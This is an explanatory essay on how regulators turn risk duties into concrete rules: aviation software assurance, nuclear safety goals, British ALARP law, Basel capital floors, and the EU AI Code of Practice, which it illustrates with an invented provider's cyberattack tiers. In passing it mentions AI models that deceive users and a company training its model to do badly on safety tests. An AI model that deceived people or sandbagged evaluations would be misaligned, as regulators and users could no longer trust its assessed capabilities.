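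Even in the 2024 revision, the FAA left the one-in-a-billion figure in the guidance, but it added a different number to the regulation. That number applies to catastrophes that require two failures, one of which could go unnoticed for more than one flight. For any given active failure, the combined probability of the hidden failures that could join with it to cause a catastrophe must now be no more than 1 in 1,000. Bombardier and Garmin wanted the FAA to define its probability terms only in guidance, where it could change them more easily, but the agency wrote the verbal definitions into the regulation.

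The same revision shows how established practice can become law. For systems that affect the loads on an airplane's structure, the FAA had proposed simpler and sometimes stricter criteria than those it had applied case by case for more than 20 years. Manufacturers and foreign regulators objected because American and European requirements would differ. The agency largely went back to its earlier criteria and wrote them into the regulation.

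### Aviation software and the limits of testing

Software does not fit this method because it fails from mistakes that are present from the first day, not from wear. Three computers running the same program will therefore make the same mistake together. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that a program is as reliable as an aircraft's most critical functions require.

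A piece of arithmetic that statisticians call the rule of three explains why. Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour. The probability that it will run for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*rt*). Testers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r* once a program with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of lasting so long:

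*e*^(−*rt*) = 0.05, so *rt* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and *t* ≈ 3/*r*

For a rate of one in a billion per hour, the required test time *t* is about 3 billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to 342 years. A single failure would lengthen the required test, and changing the program would raise doubts about whether the earlier hours still counted.

Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

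They also considered several shortcuts, such as fixing bugs as they turn up, measuring how fast the program improves and extrapolating. In an earlier experiment they reanalyzed, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

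Another shortcut is to copy the hydraulic example. Separate teams write three versions of the program, and the aircraft acts on the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the aircraft runs them once a second, the chance of a wrong majority in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. But people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than by chance.

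Testers also cannot check whether software versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably not reveal one joint failure.

Speeding up the tests works for some programs. If a system acts only once a month and testers can simulate each action in a tenth of a second, they could reach the target in about 16 days. But flight control software typically handles at least ten inputs every second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

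Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Butler and Finelli saw two options, both unattractive. Regulators could accept a much higher failure rate, which testers could verify, or stop trying to establish the rate by experiment.

Aviation regulators have in practice taken the second course. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C, a technical standard from the industry body RTCA, as one way to satisfy the software requirements. A developer first works out how bad the consequences would be if the software went wrong, which determines a level from A (catastrophic) to E (none). Each level except E has a list of objectives, with 71 at level A and 26 at level D. For example, if a level A program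 deploys the wing spoilers when the airplane is on the ground and the throttles are at idle, tests must show that each of those two conditions can change the program's decision by itself.

Meeting DO-178C's objectives does not produce a failure rate for the software. The standard's stated purpose is to provide a certain "level of confidence in safety". It left largely implicit why meeting its objectives would justify that confidence, and NASA researchers set out the argument in a report for the FAA. The list of objectives for a given software level is the same however likely the particular program is to fail. For software, then, the duty no longer depends much on probability, and the severity of a failure determines how much work a developer must do.

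A list that depends on severity can fail badly if the developer misjudges the severity. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after a flight control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor. According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, Boeing had classified unintended activation of this function in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic. Under the limits in the table above, a major failure is allowed to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single faults does not apply to it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond quickly. The analysis relied on an assumption here because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors.

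### Nuclear power: numbers beside older rules

American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, but Congress never defined the phrase with a number. For years the regulator relied on engineering rules that required backup cooling, several physical barriers around the fuel, and designs that could withstand specified accidents.

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on how much risk from nuclear plants was acceptable. Its safety goals included two comparisons with other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Using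 the accident and cancer rates of the time, NRC staff converted these into yearly risks of about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million. The Commission presented the goals as policy aims, so a plant did not break the law just by missing one.

The goals are difficult to apply directly because, to estimate a neighbor's risk of death, analysts have to work out how often the fuel might melt, how much radioactive material would escape, which way the wind would carry it and how quickly people would leave. The NRC therefore adopted subsidiary limits on events earlier in an accident. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release, one that reaches people before they can evacuate, less than once in 100,000 years. A plant that meets the second limit also meets the prompt-death goal, as long as a release would kill, on average, no more than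 one in 20 of the people within a mile.

The 1986 statement suggested a limit of less than one "large release" in a million reactor-years, and left the NRC staff to examine the idea. The staff could not produce a workable definition of a large release to go with that number, and the NRC ended the work in 1993.

Core damage is too rare for analysts to estimate its probability by counting cases, so they calculate it from the rates of more common events, as aircraft engineers do. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Its emergency generators all fail to start in 1 in 500 of those outages, and operators then fail to restore power in time in 1 in 10 of those cases. The yearly probability of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. A real analysis adds up the probabilities of a very large number of such sequences. Plants have plenty of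 records of power cuts and generator faults, but fewer of how operators behave in an emergency.

The NRC's 1998 Regulatory Guide 1.174 shows how the agency uses the results when a plant wants to change the terms of its license, for instance to keep a pump out of service longer for repairs.

| Increase in yearly core damage probability | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Normally considers it, without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
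| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release are ten times stricter. Meeting the numerical limits is only one of the guide's five principles. The other four require the plant to comply with existing regulations (unless it is asking for an exemption), keep independent layers of defense, maintain adequate safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change. In a 1999 policy paper, the Commission declined to endorse decisions based solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment.

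The 2011 Fukushima disaster showed why regulators keep the older rules. A tsunami flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment together, so a single cause disabled backups that could have survived separate faults. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plant operators to prepare equipment and procedures for losing all normal and backup AC power in an extreme natural event. Operators could not avoid the order by calculating that such an event was very unlikely at their site.

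Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes numerical targets in pairs, with an upper and a lower level. For a person outside a plant, the levels for the yearly risk of death from accidents are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. For an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. The regulator expects new plants at least to meet the upper levels. Once a plant reaches the lower level, inspectors need not press for more, but its operator still has a legal duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Only some of the regulator's limits, such as those on radiation doses in normal operation, are legally binding.

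### Workplace safety: good practice instead of calculation

The same duty applies to almost every workplace in Britain. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, an employer must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually describe as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal had interpreted similar words before the Act in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. It said the risk should be weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

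An employer could treat this as a calculation. Suppose an explosion at a plant would kill ten people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in each of the plant's remaining 25 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, eliminating the danger is worth 10 × 0.0001 × 25 × £2 million, or £50,000. The employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit, so it might have to spend up to, say, ten times as much. These figures are invented, and neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed the multiple.

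HSE, the workplace safety regulator, has published general risk limits too. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 was intolerable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regarded a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Analysts use figures like these mainly in hazardous industries such as chemicals and offshore oil.

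Most employers never do a cost-benefit calculation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises its inspectors that deciding whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) usually means comparing an employer's precautions with "relevant good practice", the precautions HSE would normally expect in that situation. Good practice comes from approved codes, HSE guidance, technical standards and sometimes agreed industry practice. HSE also warns that a cost-benefit analysis alone cannot show that an employer has done enough.

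The control of legionella, a bacterium that can grow in water systems and cause a deadly form of pneumonia, is a typical example. Employers must assess and control the risk, and HSE has an approved code on how to do so. The accompanying guidance recommends storing hot water at 60°C or above and keeping cold water below 20°C where possible. A hotel manager can check both temperatures with a thermometer, but very few could estimate the yearly probability that a guest will catch the disease from a shower.

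Approved codes have a legal effect that ordinary guidance lacks, even though ignoring one is not itself an offense. Under section 17 of the Act, if prosecutors prove that a defendant failed to follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the matter that part covers as proved unless the defendant satisfies the court that it complied with the law in some other way. Section 40 already requires defendants to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did, although the burden of proof in criminal cases normally falls on the prosecution. In 2002 the Court of Appeal rejected an argument that this violated the right to a fair trial.

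Suppose guests fall ill at two hotels. The first followed the approved code, and in HSE's view it has done enough on the matters the code covers. The second used a new disinfection system that may have been better, but it has to produce evidence of that in court, perhaps years later and after an outbreak that makes the system look bad. Both methods may be legal, but a cautious manager has good reason to follow the code.

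Following good practice can also leave safety improvements undiscovered. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is important for showing that a system's risks are ALARP. He demonstrates that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Technical standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so an engineer who only follows them may miss a chance to reduce risk. His argument is compatible with Butler and Finelli's, since testing can support a modest reliability claim even when it cannot support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

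### Banking: a floor under the models

Banks have far more data on failure than aircraft makers do, because borrowers often default. International rules require a bank to fund part of its lending with its own capital, such as shareholders' money, so that it can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes the rules, and national authorities put them into law. Its first agreement, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of "risk-weighted" assets and sorted loans into a few broad categories. An ordinary company loan counted in full, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy.

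Under Basel II, published in 2004, banks with their supervisor's approval could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Some could also estimate how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. They entered these estimates into a formula from the Basel Committee, which set the capital needed to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Banks needed at least five years of data for the default estimates.

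A bank's estimate of default probability has a large effect on how much capital it needs. Suppose a bank has €100 million of mortgages and expects to lose 20% of the value of any loan that defaults. Under the Basel formula, it needs about €2 million of capital if it estimates the yearly default probability at 1%, and about €1.25 million if it estimates 0.5%. Capital is expensive for banks, which gives them a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

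In 2013 the Basel Committee published tests of how consistently banks assessed risk. In one, 32 large international banks assessed many of the same governments, banks and companies. They broadly agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk, but differed considerably on how risky each one was. The Committee calculated that these differences could move an outlying bank's reported capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. For 22 of the 32 banks, the effect was within 1 point. Large companies, banks and governments seldom default, so the participants had little data to check their estimates against. In a broader analysis of more than 100 banks, the Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to differences in what the banks owned.

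The Committee responded in 2017 with an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but it must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the Committee's standard tables, and the total it uses cannot be lower than 72.5% of the result. In the standard tables, a typical mortgage for 70% of a home's value has a weight of 30%. If the bank in the example owned nothing else, the floor would work like this:

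| Bank's estimate of yearly default probability | Capital required by its own model | Capital required with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €2.01 million | €2.01 million |
| 0.5% | €1.25 million | €1.74 million |
| 0.25% | €0.76 million | €1.74 million |

In the last two rows, the bank's estimate no longer affects the requirement. The law still refers to the probability of default, but at the margin the standard table determines how much capital the bank needs. The European Union is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

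For some risks, the Committee stopped banks from using their own models. Basel II had let banks model their operational risk, which includes fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, and estimate a loss so large that only one year in a thousand would be worse, but few banks had more than a decade or so of good records. The 2017 reforms replaced those models with a formula based on a bank's income and, usually, its past losses. The Committee also stopped banks from estimating their own losses on defaulted loans to large companies and other banks, though they could still estimate how likely those borrowers were to default.

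### Where probability survived

Regulators kept using probability where they had records of failures and a model for combining them that engineers or supervisors accepted. They could do this even when the disaster itself was very rare. Too few reactors have melted down to measure a rate of one in 10,000 years, but generators fail often enough to measure, and analysts broadly agree on how to estimate the risk of a meltdown from such failures. Even where regulators used probability, they added requirements that did not depend on the estimate, such as the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe in an aircraft.

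Without such records or an accepted model, regulators usually turned to requirements that were easier to check. They gave software developers lists of objectives and aircraft makers design requirements for escape equipment. Banks got fixed formulas and floors, which are crude but hard to manipulate. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes quantitative modeling as best practice in nuclear safety and aviation, but aviation regulators do without it for software and evacuations. The paper also accepts that estimates for some AI risks have unacceptably large error bars. There are few records of AI catastrophes that could help narrow them.

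A lack of data does not explain every case. A small employer would probably follow an HSE code even if good statistics existed, because doing its own analysis would cost more than the precautions. The output floor also covers mortgages, even though banks have millions of mortgage records. Part of the problem there was that banks made the estimates themselves and saved money when the estimates were low.

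## What did the EU Code of Practice turn the duty to manage systemic risk into?

Like banks under Basel II, AI developers in the EU assess the risk of their own products, but they lack the banks' formula and records of past defaults. The EU AI Act defines risk and requires developers to manage it, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) sets out how. The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they have to define the limits of acceptable risk in terms of what a model can do.

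### The duty in the AI Act

The AI Act tied systemic risk to model capability before anyone drafted the Code. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but defines "systemic risk" more narrowly. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights, and be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model. Because "high-impact" is defined relative to the most advanced models, a model could lose that status when newer ones overtake it, even if it is as dangerous as before.

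To help officials identify models with systemic risk more quickly, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (*Article 51*, European Commission edition). The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider may contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), it must base its argument on the model's capabilities.

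Under *Article 55*, reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the main duty of providers of these models is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", whether the risks come from developing, selling or using the model. They must also test their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that they should assess and mitigate risks continuously, for example by adopting risk-management policies. Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

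The Act therefore uses all three of the triggers that Koessler and colleagues compared, in sequence. A model trained with enough compute is presumed to be highly capable, high capability brings it under the stricter rules, and the risks it poses determine what the provider must do.

The compute trigger is already becoming outdated. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter assumed that the stricter rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the figure or consider capability-based thresholds. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.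 The figure was still in the Act in late July 2026.

### From the first draft to the final Code

Thirteen independent experts served as the Code's chairs and vice-chairs, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the 13 led the work on the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The drafts came out on November 14, 2024, December 19, 2024 and March 11, 2025, as Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records. The final version followed on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

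At first the drafters planned to attach key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of the Code's requirements. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included samples, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a provider had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The drafters also considered "if-then" requirements, under which a provider whose model had capability X would adopt safeguards Y and track them with indicators Z.

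Three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators, strengthened the reporting requirements instead, and said not to expect any KPIs in the final version. The loss for safety was probably small, at least judging by samples like the one above, which measured whether a provider had done the paperwork, so a company could have scored 100% with badly chosen limits.

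Other changes had more effect on how providers judge risk. The Code uses "systemic risk tiers", levels that a provider defines in advance and later compares with its model. The drafters changed the requirements for these tiers twice.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a provider may define its tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale and type of use, or a mixture | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, numerical risk estimates, or a mixture | Always capabilities; propensities, risk estimates and other metrics are optional additions |
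| Risks that need tiers | Every risk the provider identifies | At least the types of risk on the Code's list | The four risks on the Code's list, and others unless tiers are unsuitable |
| Common scale for all providers | Where possible | No | No |
| KPIs | Yes, as samples | No | No |

Propensities are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as deceiving its users. Under earlier drafts, a provider could have defined a tier entirely by expected harm, such as €100 million of expected damage a year. Under the final Code, it can use that figure only alongside a description of what the model can do.

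The drafters also relaxed the requirements for risk estimates in the same round of drafting that made capability compulsory. The March draft required providers to give estimates in numbers "where possible and appropriate", and in a form they could compare with their limits. The final text contains neither requirement, so giving probabilities as numbers became optional.

One reason for the shift toward capabilities appears in the drafters' notes on forecasting. The drafters had asked providers to predict when a future model would reach each tier. Stakeholders replied that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict than capabilities, and the March draft required forecasts only for capabilities. Nuclear regulators set limits on core damage for much the same reason.

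### Commitments 1 to 4

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divides ten Commitments into more specific Measures. Providers that sign the Code, called signatories, promise to follow them. The first four Commitments cover the process from writing a safety policy to deciding whether to release a model.

Under Commitment 1, the provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will keep systemic risks "acceptable". Adding that word gives the open-ended duty to mitigate a stopping point. The framework must set out and justify the provider's tiers, describe the safeguards needed at each one, and forecast when its models will exceed the highest tier already reached. The provider must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part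 of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must review the framework at least once a year after release.

Under Commitment 2, the provider identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

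The provider must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of systemic risks. The provider gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past incidents, and tests the model. It then works out how the model could lead to harm and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. After release, it monitors the model and gives outside researchers access to it.

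Under Commitment 4, the provider compares what it has learned with its tiers and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if they all are. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the process from Commitment 2 onward. Until it finds the risks acceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict access or recall it, as necessary.

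### Estimating the risk and setting the limit

Measure 3.4 is the part of the Code closest to the Act's definition of risk. Providers "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for every systemic risk they identify, using methods that are at least state of the art. They may express the result in numbers, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or in words. For example, they may describe the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high", or label the whole risk "moderate".

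Words are a reasonable choice when nobody can defend a number, and a guess of 0.3% could mislead people more than "unlikely" would. But two analysts can agree on "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000, and later events will seldom prove either wrong.

Measure 4.1 is stricter about the form of the tiers. Providers must define them in terms of capabilities, they must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The tiers "may additionally incorporate" risk estimates. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four compulsory ones, a provider may use another criterion, but it must use capability-based tiers for compulsory risks such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

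The two Measures are linked because the provider must consider the whole analysis, including the estimate of probability and severity, when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight to give the estimate, so a provider could treat it as decisive, or could mention it in the report and rely on the tiers.

The glossary describes a tier as corresponding to "a certain level of systemic risk". Capability therefore serves as a proxy for risk, and the proxy is only as good as the reasoning that connects the two. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies derive capability thresholds from a stated level of acceptable risk. The Code requires a provider to justify its tiers, but not to state a maximum probability of catastrophe.

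### One provider's cyberattack risk

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to sell it in Europe. It has notified the Commission and written a framework with these tiers for cyberattacks:

| Tier | What the model can do | How Larkfield measures it | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up the work of trained security staff | Finds at least half of the planted flaws in a set of test programs | Monitoring for misuse |
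| 2 | Guide an untrained person through an attack on a poorly defended network | Completes at least 5 of 10 simulated attacks | Filters that block at least 90% of harmful requests |
| 3 | Attack a well-defended industrial network without human help | Completes at least 2 of 10 simulated attacks | Access for vetted customers only |

Larkfield's staff write a scenario in which a small criminal gang with ordinary computer skills uses the model to shut down hospitals in several countries and demand ransoms. They study past attacks on hospitals and find out what competing models can already do. Then they test their own model. The Code requires them to give the testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because the customer version's refusals might hide what the model can do. The testers must also be at least as good at getting results from the model as the criminals in the scenario.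 The Code describes 20 business days as enough time for most such tests. Larkfield must normally have independent outsiders test the model too.

The model completes seven of the ten attacks on poorly defended networks, so it has clearly reached tier 2. It completes none of the ten on industrial networks, but this doesn't rule out tier 3, because a model with a 20% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Larkfield therefore runs 30 attacks on industrial networks instead of ten. All of them fail, which would happen only about once in 800 times if the true success rate were 20%.

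Larkfield's analysts next estimate the risk under Measure 3.4. They put the chance that a gang will carry out such an attack with the model's help at 1% to 3% a year, and the damage at €50 million to €200 million. The expected damage is therefore €0.5 million to €6 million a year, a twelvefold range. The measure also allows estimates in words, so they could have written "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the damage.

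Larkfield decides whether the risk is acceptable by looking at its safeguards. Its framework requires filters that block 90% of harmful requests, plus a safety margin of five percentage points because attackers may find new ways around the filters. In the first round of tests the filters block 92%, which is below the combined threshold of 95%, so the risk is unacceptable. Larkfield improves the filters, starts checking customers' identities and repeats the process. This time the filters block 97%, and the company decides to release the model.

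By the release date, Larkfield must normally give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion, such as a newly published method of defeating the filters. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the release first. If Larkfield later has good reason to doubt its conclusion, it must update the report.

The estimate of 1% to 3% had little influence on this decision. If the analysts had written 0.1%, the model would still have been in tier 2 and needed the same filters. An estimate of 30% would have been harder to ignore, since Larkfield would have had to explain to the AI Office why such a likely attack was acceptable. Larkfield could also have written its framework differently, for example by requiring stronger safeguards whenever expected damage exceeded €5 million a year, which the Code permits but does not require.

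Safeguards, however, did affect the outcome, since a careless company with an equally capable model would have failed. To that extent, the rule in the example does not depend on capability alone. The example does not show how many companies work as carefully as Larkfield.

### Comparisons with other models

In two other places, the Code reduces a provider's work if its model is no more capable than an existing one. Commitment 6 requires providers to protect their models from theft and unauthorized access, but it exempts a model that is less capable than any one model that is free for anyone to download. This is probably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

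The exemption is easy to use, but it could leave gaps. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, and the Code does not explain how to compare them overall. The exemption will also cover more models as downloadable ones improve, without any change to the text. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk and has no such exemption, so a provider that relied on the Code's exemption might still have to show that its protection was adequate.

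The other provision, in Appendix 2, concerns "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider picks a reference model whose risks it has no good reason to think unacceptable. The reference model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full process, with a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about how it works. The new model then qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

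- The provider does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- Nothing known about its design, tendencies or safeguards would make it materially riskier.

A provider whose model qualifies does not have to arrange independent outside testing for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the updated reports that it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

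Benchmark scores are the easiest condition to check, but they are not sufficient. A model with the same scores and weaker safeguards would fail the third condition, at least if the provider knew about the weakness. The reference model is a bigger concern, because an older model can serve as the reference without having completed the Code's full process. The March draft was narrower. It required the reference model to have been through the process and the new model to be a direct descendant of the reference model, such as a compressed or retrained version.

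These shortcuts save effort, as Kaplow's model would predict. They work less well when an AI model's risk changes because of events outside the model. If criminals became much better at using AI, a new model with the same scores as its predecessor might be more dangerous than the predecessor was on its release. The third condition only compares the two models, so it might not reveal the change. The provider would have to notice the change through its monitoring and conclude that the reference model was no longer safe. It would then have six months to find another reference model or carry out the full process.

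### What keeps the Code open

Several provisions require a provider to do more than check its tiers. Under Measure 4.1, it must justify how the tiers ensure that the risks are acceptable, so a precise but badly chosen definition isn't enough. If Larkfield had set tier 3 at ten successful attacks out of ten, it would have had to explain why a model that succeeded nine times out of ten needed no further safeguards.

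The safety margin is open-ended too. It must be "appropriate" and allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model might improve after the tests, or the testers might have missed some of what it could do. The Code gives no figure for the margin, so Larkfield's five percentage points might not be enough.

Providers also have to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, even if each separate risk is. Suppose a model creates four independent risks of catastrophe, each with a probability of 1% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A company that accepts each 1% risk might well reject an overall risk of 3.9%. But a company that has described each risk as "unlikely" cannot do this calculation and has to rely on a general impression. This is probably the hardest decision in the Code to turn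 into a test of capabilities, because the test scores for four risks cannot be combined into a measure of overall risk.

The Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, discourage literal-minded compliance. Signatories agree to interpret every Commitment and Measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that trained its model to do badly on the tests would struggle to argue that it had met that purpose. If signatories are unsure how to read the Code's list of risks, they must return to the Act's definition, which includes probability and severity.

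Under another recital, if a provider can show that a different and more efficient method is at least as safe, others should recognize the method as an advance and consider adopting it. This encouragement is general, and only some Measures turn it into a definite option. For example, a provider may replace the listed security precautions with others that achieve the same objectives, as long as it explains why. The provider bears the burden of justifying the change, much as the British hotel with the new disinfection system does.

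The Code often refers to the "state of the art". Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. The requirements can therefore rise as methods improve, without an amendment. But companies also have a reason to watch one another, and a cautious one may decide that the safest framework is one that looks like everybody else's. Black described the same danger in principles-based financial regulation.

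### What the Code fixes and what providers choose

The Code is most exact about what outsiders can check. A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. The listed precautions for unreleased models include encryption of at least 256 bits. Every provider must protect its models against outside attackers as capable as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code also includes a small safe harbor for how a company allocates responsibility internally. A provider is presumed to have done enough if it sets up certain arrangements that suit its risks, such as a risk committee and a senior executive for risk who does not also run product development.

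The amount of risk that a provider may take is much less definite.

| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Chosen by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four compulsory risks and a search for others | Which others to include, and the scenarios for each |
| Estimates | Probability and severity, by methods at least as good as the state of the art | Words or numbers, and the particular method |
| Tiers | Based on capabilities and measurable, with at least one not yet reached | What each tier describes, the tests, the passing scores, and whether to add risk estimates |
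| Safety margin | Must exist and allow for three kinds of uncertainty | Its size |
| Safeguards | Must suit the risk and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which ones to use at each tier |
| Release | Only if the provider finds the risks acceptable | What counts as acceptable, with reasons |

The Code has therefore hardened the procedure far more than the limits. Every signatory must follow the same steps and describe its limits in the same kind of language, but signatories can set different limits. A competitor of Larkfield's could require eight successful attacks out of ten for tier 3, where Larkfield requires two. A model that completed five attacks would then need restricted access at Larkfield but only filters at the competitor. The AI Office would receive both frameworks and could question the competitor's reasons. It could not point to a common scale in the Code, because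 the drafters removed the requirement for one in March 2025 to let providers define their tiers in different ways.

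## Is the EU Code still voluntary now that the AI Act is enforced?

The Code is still legally voluntary. A provider can refuse to sign it, sign only one chapter or withdraw later, and the European Commission cannot fine anyone merely for departing from it. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking the AI Act itself, so it has to judge whether they have mitigated systemic risk well enough. The Code is the most detailed account the Commission has endorsed of how to mitigate that risk. The Commission supervises signatories by checking whether they follow the Code, and suggests that other providers compare their own measures with it.

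### What following the Code proves

Article 55 of the Act gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They can follow a harmonised technical standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until one exists, they can rely on a code of practice. Or they can persuade the Commission that some other method is adequate.

| Route | Legal effect | What the Commission can still dispute |
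|---|---|---|
| Harmonised technical standard | The law presumes that the provider complies with the duties the technical standard covers | Whether the provider really followed it, and any duties it leaves out |
| The Code | The provider may use it to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | Whether the provider followed it and, in principle, whether that was enough |
| Other means | The provider must show that its own measures are adequate | Any part of the provider's case |

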